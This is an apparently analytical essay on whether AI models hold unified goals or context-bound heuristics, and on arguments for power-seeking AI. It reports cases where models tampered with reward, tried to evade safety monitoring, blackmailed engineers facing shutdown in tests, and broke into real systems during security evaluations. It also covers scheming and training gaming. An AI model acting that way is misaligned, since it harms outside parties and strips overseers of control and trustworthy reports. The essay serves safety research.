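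However, the same kind of training can produce misbehaviour that appears only in certain contexts. Zershaaneh Qureshi's summary of an interview with the researcher Owain Evans describes a model trained on a mixture of harmful seafood recipes and normal recipes for other food. It generally behaved well but became misaligned whenever a prompt mentioned the sea, even if the prompt was unrelated to cooking. When MacDiarmid and colleagues gave their cheating model the usual training for conversation, its behaviour similarly improved in some contexts but not in others. In both cases the misbehaviour covers many topics once something triggers it. Shard theory allows for this, because it limits when a shard is active but doesn't specify much about how much the shard can influence while active.

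In a larger version of this experiment, *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model the size of Claude Opus, one of Anthropic's large models, on 80 of the company's training environments that they knew a model could cheat in. The resulting model, Hacker-Opus, attacked outside systems in simulated security tests, tampered with its own reward and tried to get round safety monitoring. A copy from before this training never made an unauthorised attack. Hacker-Opus's written reasoning focused heavily on satisfying the grader. The model appeared aligned when there was no clear grader, or no misconduct that a grader would reward. Qi and colleagues found no sign that it tried to preserve itself or cared about reward beyond the current task.

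Hacker-Opus was a language model trained on many tasks, so it falls under both exceptions Turner allowed to his argument about reward. One can describe it as having a single desire, to score well on the current task, which gives it no reason to misbehave when it isn't being graded. One can also describe it as a well-behaved model with bad habits triggered by signs of grading.

The model's beliefs could help to distinguish between these descriptions. A model that wants a high score should change its behaviour when it learns that the grader rewards something else, much as the rats pressed less once pellets had made them ill. *RL creates split personas*, a 2026 post by Jan Betley, mentions an experiment of this kind, in which models became more likely to follow the grader's preferences as reinforcement learning went on. This supports the view that models want to please the grader. Betley contrasts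 it with the view that training creates several characters, each tied to a context, which better explains cases like the seafood model. He doesn't choose between the two views and suggests that they may apply to different types of case. A reply to the post adds that grader-pleasing always depends on the kind of task, even in models that researchers had trained to care about a particular authority.

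A model that reliably follows its grader might do so for different reasons. OpenAI defines reward-seeking as representing the grader and acting on beliefs about what it rewards. The company notes that this definition covers both a model that values approval for its own sake and one that seeks approval to protect another objective, for instance by avoiding modification. The two would behave alike as long as approval served that other objective.

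### Teaching reasons and teaching refusals

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried to get good behaviour to spread, whereas in emergent misalignment bad behaviour spreads by accident. They used three tests that place a model in a fictional dilemma with an unethical way out: blackmailing an engineer who is about to shut it down, sabotaging research, or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs, averaged over the three tests.

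Training the model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which an AI declined the unethical option lowered the rate only to 15%. When the example answers also discussed the AI's values and why the option was wrong, the rate fell to about 3%. With nearly three times as much of this data, it fell to about 1%.

A very different set of examples worked as well with a twenty-eighth of the data. In these, a user asked for advice about an ethical dilemma, and the AI gave a careful answer in line with Anthropic's constitution for Claude, the document that sets out how it should behave and why. The AI wasn't in a dilemma itself and had no tools to act on one. These conversations could hardly have taught it a heuristic triggered by threats of shutdown, so the result is good evidence that training changed something more general.

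A version of the advice data that left out the last step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better, gave a rate of 19%, barely below where the model had started, so the subject matter alone didn't produce the effect. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching a model why an action is right can work better than showing it the action. A realist can say that the model came to care about honesty and about not harming people. But it might instead have learned a very general habit of going through the ethical considerations before acting.

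Training on cases like the test reduced misbehaviour on the test but not in separate automated audits, where the model trained on advice did best. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such cases, almost never resorted to blackmail, but in situations unlike its training it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. So Anthropic could produce either a local change or a broad one in closely related models by choosing different examples. The answer to whether behaviour comes from one motive or many heuristics therefore probably differs between trained networks.

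Two further results are hard to explain if a single set of values guides everything the model does. Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Models trained on documents about the constitution gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe. A desire to avoid harm shouldn't depend on the AI's name, unless that desire belongs to one of the characters the network can play.

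What a model learns from examples also depends on its earlier training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models given identical fine-tuning could adopt different values because they had previously been trained on different documents about their intended character. Suppose two models learn to recommend the cheaper of two phones, one after training on documents that describe it as valuing thrift and the other after training on documents that describe it as valuing simple products. They may agree about every phone in the training data but disagree about a cheap phone with a hundred features. The same ambiguity arises with the frog that snaps at both flies and black dots, but here the trainers can influence which values a model adopts.

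Jack Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This counts against the idea that a model has one central set of values that any good training example will change. It is weaker evidence that the model has no broad motives, because the training may have instilled a local habit without affecting them.

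### Steady errors and scattered ones

Another way to look for a motive is to give a model the same task many times and examine its mistakes. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask whether capable models fail by steadily pursuing the wrong thing or by being "a hot mess" whose actions serve no goal. They use a standard statistical identity:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average result is from the correct result, and variance is how much the results scatter around their average. Incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance.

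Suppose a manager repeatedly asks three assistants to order ten boxes of paper:

| Assistant | Boxes ordered | Average | Bias² | Variance | Error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | always 14 | 14 | 16 | 0 | 16 | 0% |
| Second | 6 or 14, equally often | 10 | 0 | 16 | 16 | 100% |
| Third | 10 or 18, equally often | 14 | 16 | 16 | 32 | 50% |

The first two are equally far from ten boxes on every order. But the first behaves as if it wanted 14, while no single target explains the second's orders.

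Hägele and colleagues applied versions of this split to Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI models and the Qwen3 family, usually with at least 30 attempts per task. The tasks included science questions, programming problems and questions about AI safety. In every setting, incoherence was higher when models reasoned longer or took more actions. Harder questions need more reasoning, which could explain this, so they also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were about as accurate as the short ones, but their errors were more incoherent.

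As Qwen3 models grew, their errors on easy questions became more coherent, while their errors on the hardest questions tended to become less coherent, though this trend was noisy. Averaging several attempts reduced the variance, as expected, but averaging can't help once an agent has taken an action it can't undo, such as sending an email.

In an experiment on learned optimisation, Hägele and colleagues trained networks to imitate, step by step, a program that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks got larger, their bias (systematic error) fell faster than their variance (inconsistency). They apparently learned where the lowest point was sooner than they learned to move towards it consistently. However, these networks learned only to copy single steps. Developers also train agents on whether a whole task succeeds, which rewards noticing an error and recovering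 from it.

Incoherence is a proportion, so it can rise while behaviour becomes steadier. If the third assistant's bias² fell to 1 and its variance to 4, its incoherence would rise from 50% to 80%, although its orders would vary less than before. Flexible pursuit of a single goal can also score as incoherent. For example, a saboteur who broke a different part of a program each time would fail different tests each time. Conversely, a heuristic would look like a steady aim if its trigger were present on every attempt.

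A larger problem is that most of these tasks give a model little occasion to want the wrong thing. A model that guesses at a chemistry question isn't pursuing a rival goal. Hägele and colleagues say they needed tasks with a definite right answer and that they don't think the training objectives for these tasks were badly specified. They worry that bias could come to dominate when objectives are badly specified, and Hacker-Opus is such a case. Their results are therefore a good reason to expect many accidents from long tasks, but a weaker reason to expect a model that has learned to cheat to do so erratically.

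### When security tests reached real systems

In 2026 Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. Each model had to find a hidden piece of text by attacking a fictional target. Its instructions said that it had no internet access, but by mistake it did. The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours. In the most worrying case, Claude Mythos 5 tried one method after another until it opened an account it needed, then published harmful software that outside systems installed. Trying new methods when old ones fail is one sign of having a goal, and a model that was merely accumulating errors would have been unlikely to get so far.

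One explanation is that the model wanted access to other people's systems. We would then expect it to seek access that its task didn't call for, keep that access, or hide what it had done. In an assessment published in September 2026, Anthropic found no attempt at concealment and no goal beyond the assigned task. This doesn't rule out such a goal, since one that happened to agree with the task would leave no separate trace, but the recorded behavior can be explained without one.

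The other explanation is that the model carried on with its task and discounted signs that its surroundings were real. In its first report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026), Anthropic said that the models had attacked real targets because they mistook them for part of the simulation, as their written reasoning often stated. The September assessment withdrew that claim as too trusting. When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence on its own, they judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly drew that conclusion at about 1% of its actions.

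Anthropic also replayed parts of the incident with altered evidence. In one set of replays, when there were stronger signs that the target was real, the model said it might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%. The model still acted outside its limits about as often as before, in roughly 45% of replays. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was real stopped it from taking its original route.

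A model can have desires even if its actions don't change with its stated beliefs. Suppose that finishing the task adds 1 to the model's utility and harming a real company subtracts 4. It maximises expected utility by continuing as long as it thinks the chance that the company is real is below 25%. Evidence that raised its estimate from 2% to 20% would change what it said but not what it did, while certainty that the company was real would make it stop. The behaviour in the replays is therefore compatible with desires to finish the task and to avoid harm.

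The model's beliefs are harder to fit into this picture. In one exchange, Mythos 5 put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When the questioner asked why it was going ahead, it called the 5% estimate a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1 or 2%. It also acknowledged possible harm more readily when told that its answer was a private note. A belief is supposed to change with the facts, as the thermometer reading in a thermostat changes with the temperature, but this one seems to have changed to suit the action. People also rationalise, and we don't usually conclude that they have no beliefs or desires.

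A third result looks more like habit than desire. Anthropic inserted a reminder that Mythos 5 was limited to the systems named in the task. When the reminder was the last thing in the model's context, it stopped in 90% of replays. When the model had taken three more turns after the reminder, it stopped in only 40%. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect". A stable desire to respect limits shouldn't fade in three turns, but a tendency to continue whatever the recent text contains might well return. Someone who thinks the model wanted to finish the task can reply that each further step made the goal more prominent. The replays aren't enough to choose between these explanations, partly because they all began from a transcript in which the model was already misbehaving.

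The other models made different mistakes. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise included it. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often. An unreleased research model at first decided that it was on a copy of the whole internet, then realised its mistake and stopped, although in most replays it carried on. A desire for access explains these cases poorly. It is better to say that each model carried on with its task, because that allows for a different mistaken belief in each case. Which explanation we accept affects which warnings about power-seeking the incidents support.

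Anthropic couldn't find a single cause in training. Biased reasoning of this kind didn't become more common during reinforcement learning, and more alignment training reduced it. Qi and colleagues think cheating during training is a plausible contributor, since Hacker-Opus misbehaved in their simulations of the incidents and the copy from before that training did not. In one simulation, Hacker-Opus attacked an outside system even after describing the system as real, so mistaken belief can't fully explain its behavior.

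In Anthropic's own reconstruction, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time, but only after correctly stating that they were in a simulation. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) covers a separate incident during testing by the UK AI Security Institute. It reports that the institute and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they can tell when they are being tested. As with the coding assistant whose reviewer was always reading its log, more tests of the same kind won't resolve this, but suppressing the model's representation of being tested might.

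## What partial eliminativism does to the case for power-seeking AI

Access to other people's computers helped Mythos 5 with its task, and it would help with many other tasks. The usual argument for expecting AI systems to seek power starts from this kind of usefulness. To seek power, in this debate, is to act to gain or keep options, resources or control because they serve many different goals. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

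1. Capable AI systems will have goals.
2. Power helps to achieve most goals.
3. Training does not ensure that a system's goals are the ones its developers intended.
4. So capable systems may seek power against our interests.

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Joe Carlsmith expects this incentive to appear by default in systems that make plans, understand their strategic situation and pursue problematic objectives. One objection is that people seek power because of their evolutionary history, which AI systems don't share. Carlsmith replies that power is useful to a planner wherever its goals came from, so the argument doesn't depend on AI systems resembling people. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad 2024) sets out a longer version of Carlsmith's argument, with further premises about whether people will be able and willing to build such systems and whether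 the result would be a permanent catastrophe.

The steps differ in what they require inside the system:

| Claim | The least it requires |
|---|---|
| Capable systems will have goals | Some desire-like state |
| Power helps to achieve most goals | A goal, even a local one, that lasts long enough for power to be useful |
| The same claim, as a theorem about optimal agents | A utility function that fits the agent's choices |
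| Training may produce the wrong goals | Local goals |
| Systems will sometimes seek power | One local goal, or only a habit |
| A system will seek power steadily, across many situations | Something close to a single goal |

Partial eliminativists who give up utility functions and single goals but keep local goals can therefore still accept the numbered argument. But they have reason to doubt the stronger claim in the last row, which many of the worst scenarios assume.

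### Three final states against one

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, gave the claim that power serves most goals a mathematical form. Suppose a robot can press its own off switch, which leads to one final state, or leave the switch alone and settle in any of three rooms. Draw a reward for each of the four final states independently from the same continuous distribution. Each state is then equally likely to have the highest reward, so

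P(the best final state is a room) = 3/4

A robot that always reaches the best final state will leave the switch alone three times in four, even though nobody gave it the goal of surviving. With 99 rooms, it would leave it alone 99 times in 100.

The theorem doesn't depend on any particular distribution. Four different rewards, such as 10, 5, 3 and 0, can be assigned to the four states in 24 ways. The off state gets the 10 in six of these, and a room gets it in the other 18. Turner and colleagues prove that in environments with a suitable symmetry, at least as many rearrangements of any reward function favour the larger set of options as favour the smaller. They measure a position's power as the average reward an optimal agent could get from there across many reward functions. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a position that leads to one final state has a power of 1/2, and one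 that offers a choice of two has a power of 2/3.

The paper applies this to the video game Pac-Man. If the player goes left, a ghost kills it and the game ends, but going right keeps thousands of outcomes available. Going right is therefore optimal under most reward functions, though most of them are nothing like the game's real score.

The proofs assume a finite environment and an agent that acts optimally. The tendency also depends on how far ahead the agent looks. If the robot cared only about the next state, the off state and the corridor leading to the rooms would be equally likely to be better. The result also depends on how we divide the environment into states. If we treat the three rooms as a single state, the probability that staying on is better falls from three in four to one in two. Counting the rooms separately makes sense if the robot could care which room it is in, but then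 we need some idea of what the robot could care about before we count.

### A dial outside the network

An eliminativist might answer that trained networks don't maximise anything. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, show that decision-makers can tend to seek power without maximising, provided that the way they make decisions can be retargeted. Retargeting is easiest to see with a maximiser. In a simplified Pac-Man, the player can die, eat an apple or eat a cherry, and these outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. A maximiser dies if death has utility 10. It eats the apple instead if death's utility is swapped with the apple's, and the cherry if death's utility is swapped with the cherry's. Each assignment of utilities that leads to death can therefore be changed into two others that lead to survival.

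The same reasoning applies to a rule that involves no utilities, such as one controlled by a dial numbered from 1 to 6, where the player dies on 1 and survives on every other number. It doesn't apply to a rule under which the player dies at every setting.

Turner and Tadepalli treat retargetability as a property of the training process rather than the trained network. The process produces different policies when developers choose different rewards. For example, experimenters had little success in changing the Sokoban network's next target by editing its activations, but training with a different reward could have produced a network with a different purpose. So Belrose and Pope's doubts about goal slots don't undermine Turner and Tadepalli's theorem.

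Turner and Tadepalli expect better training algorithms to be easier to retarget. In the adventure game Montezuma's Revenge, an older algorithm called DQN never learns to leave the first room, so rewarding it for items in other rooms can't get it to leave. An algorithm that explores more thoroughly can learn to fetch whatever its designers reward.

Whether most settings favour survival depends on what the settings control. At the start of that game, the player has five possible actions. Suppose it will die unless it climbs down, which is one of the five. If the settings assign rewards to final outcomes, most favour climbing down, because survival leaves more outcomes within reach. If they assign rewards to the first action itself, four settings in five favour a different action, and the player dies. A network made of simple reflexes is more like the second case, since its training has strengthened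 particular actions in particular situations, so the theorem gives no reason to expect it to protect its options. Turner and Tadepalli agree that this kind of retargetability seems less worrying, but add that it is also less useful. Developers who want agents that reach results by whatever route works will try to build agents that can be retargeted towards different outcomes.

### From possible goals to learned goals

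Developers don't choose rewards at random, and training rules out many goals. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, therefore count only the goals for which a system's behaviour in training was the best possible. In the game CoinRun, these include both reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level.

They then put the system in a new situation where it can either shut down or continue, and from which it can't return to any state it visited in training. Training didn't constrain the rewards of the new states, so we can rearrange them and still have a goal consistent with training. If such a goal favours shutting down, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state that the system could visit again and again makes continuing the better choice. With n such states, each goal that favours shutdown has n counterparts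 that favour avoiding it, so at least n/(n + 1) of the goals favour avoiding shutdown, or 90% when n is nine.

Repeat visits matter because shutdown pays only once. Suppose each reward counts for 10% less than it would have one step earlier. Staying for ever in a state worth one point a step is then worth

1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 points

so shutdown has to pay more than ten points to be the better choice. Krakovna and Kramar also assume that no reward is negative. Without that assumption, a system that disliked every state it could reach might shut down to escape them.

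They also assume that the system learns a goal, and that training picks this goal at random from those that fit. An eliminativist will deny that the system learns a goal, but a realist should be at least as doubtful about the random choice. Turner, whose theorems the result extends, criticised it using the network that steers a mouse to cheese. The cheese was always near the top right corner in training, so going to the cheese in the training mazes and to the bottom left in all others fits the training as well as always going to the cheese. Turner predicted that in new mazes the mouse would go sometimes to the cheese and sometimes to the top right corner, and it did, though hardly any goal picked at random would produce this behaviour.

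Krakovna replied that one can predict power-seeking without predicting everything else a system will do. She also suggested that motives based on things that correlated with reward in training would probably favour some power-seeking. They might, but this needs a separate argument for each likely motive. For example, a mouse drawn to cheese and corners isn't obviously drawn to power, and the fraction n/(n + 1) doesn't show whether it is.

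Turner now regrets the thousands of hours he spent on power-seeking theorems and has said that he sometimes imagines retracting the papers. He thinks optimal policies are a misleading model of trained networks, and that his first paper encouraged readers to confuse the reward used in training with what a system wants. He has been less critical of the work on retargeting, which he thinks is informative about systems that choose actions to bring about outcomes they care about. The theorems can't show whether training produces such systems.

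### Useful power and sought power

Even an agent with goals may not seize power that would help it achieve some of them, because its other goals may count against doing so. Thorstad separates three claims: that power would help with many goals, that many agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. As an example, he says more money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare.

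Thorstad's point applies well to a bundle of shards, because any one of them might weigh against taking power. But shards that conflict on everything else could also all favour power. The child who wants juice in the kitchen and play in the garden could use a key to the back door in both places. A bundle of local goals might therefore favour power more consistently than any of the things power could be used for. Much depends on whether the bundle also contains something that weighs against taking power, and whether that is active when the opportunity arises.

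Thorstad also objects that the theorems ignore designers. If the robot's engineers can make shutdown the most rewarding state in 95% of training runs, it will resist shutdown in at most 5% of them, not 75%. The engineers might do much worse, but that claim needs evidence about how hard the engineering is, which a count of all possible rewards doesn't provide.

According to Thorstad, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow has found that if we assume little about designers, we can expect agents with different goals to converge only on keeping their options open, keeping their present goals, and leaving less to chance. These are milder than gathering power over others. Someone who buys a refundable train ticket, for example, keeps her options open without controlling anyone. But a system that wants to keep its options and its goals has two reasons to resist being switched off or retrained. Gallow's result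 therefore weakens the case that AI will accumulate resources more than the case that it will resist correction.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) accepts that there is some truth in the idea that many agents share power as a goal, but doubts how much we can predict from it. It argues that we can more reliably predict that agents will seek power when they have a chance of absolute or near-absolute power. A second delivery van is useful only for some goals, while control over every road, port and factory would help with almost any large project. But a robot whose only goal is to clear the table in front of it has no use for that much power. Denying that trained systems have far-reaching goals therefore weakens the prediction in the case where it is otherwise strongest.

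### Counting schemers

A system might behave well during training so that it can seek power afterward, which Carlsmith calls scheming. In the strict version of his counting argument, a non-schemer needs fairly specific goals to earn high reward, but a schemer could have almost any long-term goal, because nearly all such goals give it a reason to behave well in training. More possible schemers than non-schemers therefore earn high reward, so other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

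In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope use the same form of argument to reach a false conclusion. Only a few specific functions give the right answers to new problems, while a function that merely memorises its training problems can answer new ones in any way at all. So, by the same reasoning, training should almost always produce memorisers. Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of functions that fit the training problems is

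19,999^(100,000,000 − 992)

The share of these that get even half of the remaining problems right is too small for standard software to calculate, yet trained networks do learn to add.

Networks can also learn the bad functions. In an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, ordinary training produced a classifier that was right on 98.5% of new examples. When the researchers deliberately rewarded errors on new examples, they found nearby settings of the weights that classified the training examples almost perfectly but did little better than chance on new ones. Ordinary training avoids such settings even though they exist.

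Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possibility unless there is a reason to favour some. Its answer depends on how we list the possibilities, as it did with the robot's rooms. The philosopher Michael Huemer tries to save the principle by applying it only to whatever explains the rest. If a network had a goal slot whose contents explained all its behaviour, he could count goals but not behaviours, and the comparison with memorising would fail. If goals only summarise behaviour, they don't explain it, and his version of the principle gives no reason to count them. Eliminativism damages the case for scheming most at this point, but one can reject the count without being an eliminativist, because a network could have real goals that training selects very unevenly.

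The comparison with addition is also limited, because the new sums are of the same kind as the training sums. A schemer would also do well on new problems of a familiar kind, because it is trying to look good. A network trained on CoinRun played well on levels it had never seen but still ran past the coin when researchers moved it. So networks' success at addition shows that training strongly favours some functions, but not that it favours the intended goal over another goal that produces the same behaviour in training.

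Carlsmith replies to Belrose and Pope that other routes to scheming remain. He finds a "hazy" version of the counting argument more compelling. On this version, there seem to be many ways for a model to end up scheming, so we should take the possibility seriously unless we have reason to think that training avoids them all. Belrose and Pope answer that people could once have said the same about memorising. This is a fair reason not to assign a high probability to scheming, but the evidence that settled the memorising question came from tests that a schemer would pass.

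Some arguments for power-seeking AI don't rely on counting possible goals. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes how a system might first acquire a misaligned goal with a broad scope, then behave well whenever it expects its supervisors to penalise bad behaviour. Its good behaviour earns reward, which strengthens the misaligned goal. This requires the goal to be active both in training and long afterwards. A shard that is active only in a certain kind of task would give the system no reason to plan for a time when the shard is inactive.

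Belrose and Pope also think networks are biased against scheming. Networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little, but a schemer has to change its behaviour completely in response to a subtle sign that it could escape. The model that misbehaved whenever a prompt mentioned the sea makes this less reassuring, since a small cue greatly changed its behaviour. They also argue that networks behave like collections of shallow networks, which would struggle with the chains of reasoning that scheming needs. Models that write out their reasoning can get round this limit, though developers can then read that reasoning.

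### Wanting without an inner goal

Nate Soares's reply to eliminativism makes no claims about what is inside a network. In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, he says a system wants an outcome "in the behaviorist sense" if it brings it about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. We wouldn't normally say that a blender wants to blend apples, but we might if it spat out the oranges someone had put in, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, whatever was going on in its circuits.

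Soares argues that success at long tasks and wanting in this sense are almost the same thing. Anyone trying to build a bridge or start a company will meet unforeseen problems. A system that switched to a new target each time would rarely finish, so one that does finish must keep returning to its original target. He adds that this target needn't be the one its developers trained it on, just as people invented birth control although evolution had selected them for having descendants. He fears that a system skilled at removing obstacles will treat an attempt to shut it down as another obstacle.

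This means the case for power-seeking AI doesn't need any of the four posits as a claim about mechanism. An eliminativist who accepts that AI systems will complete year-long projects can't avoid the danger by denying that those systems have desires. A reviewer of Soares's post points out that an investor who complains that AI can't yet run a company is making the same observation as a worried researcher who is relieved that it doesn't seem to want anything. Developers are working to remove this limitation.

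However, Soares's argument supports a weaker conclusion than the one he draws. Paul Christiano, in the discussion of *ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, agrees that more powerful systems will probably want more things in the behavioural sense but thinks Soares overstates the connection. Soares gives writing books with a lot of foreshadowing as an example of a long task, and Christiano points out that a writer can decide what will happen, make a note of it, and then add hints while writing. Each step is ordinary, and the note keeps the steps consistent.

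A desire may belong to a larger system built around a model. Suppose a program prompts a language model each morning for the next step towards selling a house, carries out that step, and reports any problems to the model the next day. Over several months, the program and model together keep working towards the sale, whatever goes wrong. But the model only responds to prompts, and would just as readily give steps for taking the house off the market. The goal is in the program, where its owner can read and change it, as with the party planner in Smallville.

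Keeping the goal in a text file makes it easier to correct but doesn't make the combination of model and program harmless. If the system forges a signature to complete the sale, the buyer is harmed just as much as if the goal were inside the model. Training could also blur the distinction between the two, because if developers reinforce a model for completing whole projects, persistence that used to come from the surrounding program may become part of the model's own policy. The model may also have habits that the owner never wrote down.

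Wanting can also stay within the limits of a task. A builder may find clever ways round a late delivery and a broken mixer to finish a roof by Friday, then go home without trying to make sure that she will be building roofs for ever. The length of the task affects how much power is worth having. Suppose it takes an agent an hour to gain access to extra computers, which then double its speed. For a task with T hours of work left,

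time with the extra computers = 1 + T/2

If an agent can spend an hour getting computers that double its speed, doing so saves time only when it has more than two hours of work left. An agent with one hour left has no use for the computers, while an agent with 100 hours left would finish 49 hours sooner. So a longer task can make power worthwhile even to a system that wants nothing beyond finishing the task.

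The security incidents fit this bounded kind of wanting. Mythos 5 did real harm within the task and was as persistent as Soares would predict, but it showed no sign of a goal beyond the task, and in replays it usually stayed within its limits when reminded of them again. This is some evidence against the inference that a persistent system will resist correction, though it comes from only one model in one kind of task.

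The reviewer of *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* describes other ways a capable system might be safe. It could want to act with integrity as well as to finish its project, and put integrity first when the two conflict. Its training might make it persistent without making betrayal seem attractive in new situations. Or people could stay in the loop and decline to build systems that pursue long projects on their own, though the reviewer admits that economic pressure works against this. Soares's argument doesn't rule out any of these options, but it implies that each requires deliberate effort.

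### What a bundle of heuristics could still do

A system without a unified goal could still seek power in some contexts. As an invented example, take the scoring scheme used for the child's shards, and suppose that a shard for finishing the task adds 3 to any plan for breaking into a server, while a shard for respecting limits subtracts an amount equal to its activation. Just after a reminder, the second shard's activation is 4, so the plan scores −1 and the system rejects it. If the activation falls to 2 a few turns later, the plan scores 1. This requires only a task that makes power useful and a restraint that weakens, not a stable desire for power. Hacker-Opus shows how severe context-dependent behaviour can be, since it seemed aligned except when a grader might reward misconduct.

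Habits could also come from the training data. If a system imitates the people in its data, as Belrose and Pope argue, it may imitate embezzlers, coup plotters and hackers. A model that has started to act like a hacker might install a back door, a hidden way to get back into the system, because that is what hackers usually do next, even if it has no use for one. A working back door would give it the same access as one installed for a purpose. An eliminativist who explains behaviour by imitation therefore has to ask what kinds of power-seeking the data contain and what would trigger them.

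The incoherent failures that Hägele and colleagues measured pose a different danger. An agent whose errors are inconsistent may delete a database on one attempt and send money to the wrong account on the next. It is unlikely to disempower anyone for long, because that would take years of consistent effort against people trying to stop it. But it can do irreversible damage, and many copies of one model may share the same weakness. If an unusual market report triggers the same bad trade in 10,000 copies, the result could resemble a coordinated attack even though the copies have no shared goal.

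Finally, a bundle of local goals may become more unified over time. Some people expect reflection to merge the goals, and Soares's argument suggests that training could too. If developers reward agents only for finishing projects that last for weeks, training will weaken habits that distract them and strengthen whatever keeps them working toward one result. This might produce a single goal for each project rather than one goal for everything. A system that is a collection of heuristics this year could be much more unified after another year of such training, so evidence about present models is a poor basis for dismissing unified goals in later ones.

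### What changes for safety work

If one goal drove everything a network did, safety researchers could try to find the state that holds it, check whether it is the intended goal, and correct it if not. A successful correction should improve the network's behaviour everywhere. If the network has a bundle of local goals and habits instead, researchers who find one bad motive learn little about how many others there are. They would have to repeat the search in different contexts and check that each correction carried over elsewhere without disturbing anything useful. Training that teaches reasons, as in Anthropic's experiments with ethical advice, could make this easier by changing behaviour in many contexts at once, but researchers would still need tests to find out how far the change had spread.

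Tests also carry over differently. Suppose a harmful habit has a trigger that appears in one conversation in 1,000. If testers try 1,000 conversations at random, the chance that they never meet the trigger is

0.999^1,000 ≈ 37%

It would appear about 1,000 times in a million conversations with real users. Good results in one context are weak evidence about another, so testers should vary the conditions most likely to matter, such as whether a grader is present, how long the agent has been working, what role the prompt gives it, and whether the agent can gain access it doesn't need.

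If a system has a unified goal, test results should carry over to more situations, but a system that wants something its developers would object to has a reason to behave well during tests. A bundle of shards has no general reason to do this, though a single shard might still respond to signs of testing. Testers may therefore miss a bundle's misbehaviour because they didn't think of the situation that triggers it, and a unified schemer's because it recognises the test. Since nobody can yet reliably tell which kind of system they have, developers need both varied tests and safeguards that would work against a system that was trying to pass them, such as limits on which accounts an agent can open and a separate monitor that can stop it. They also need to test again after each round of training on longer tasks, because that training could turn one kind of system into the other.
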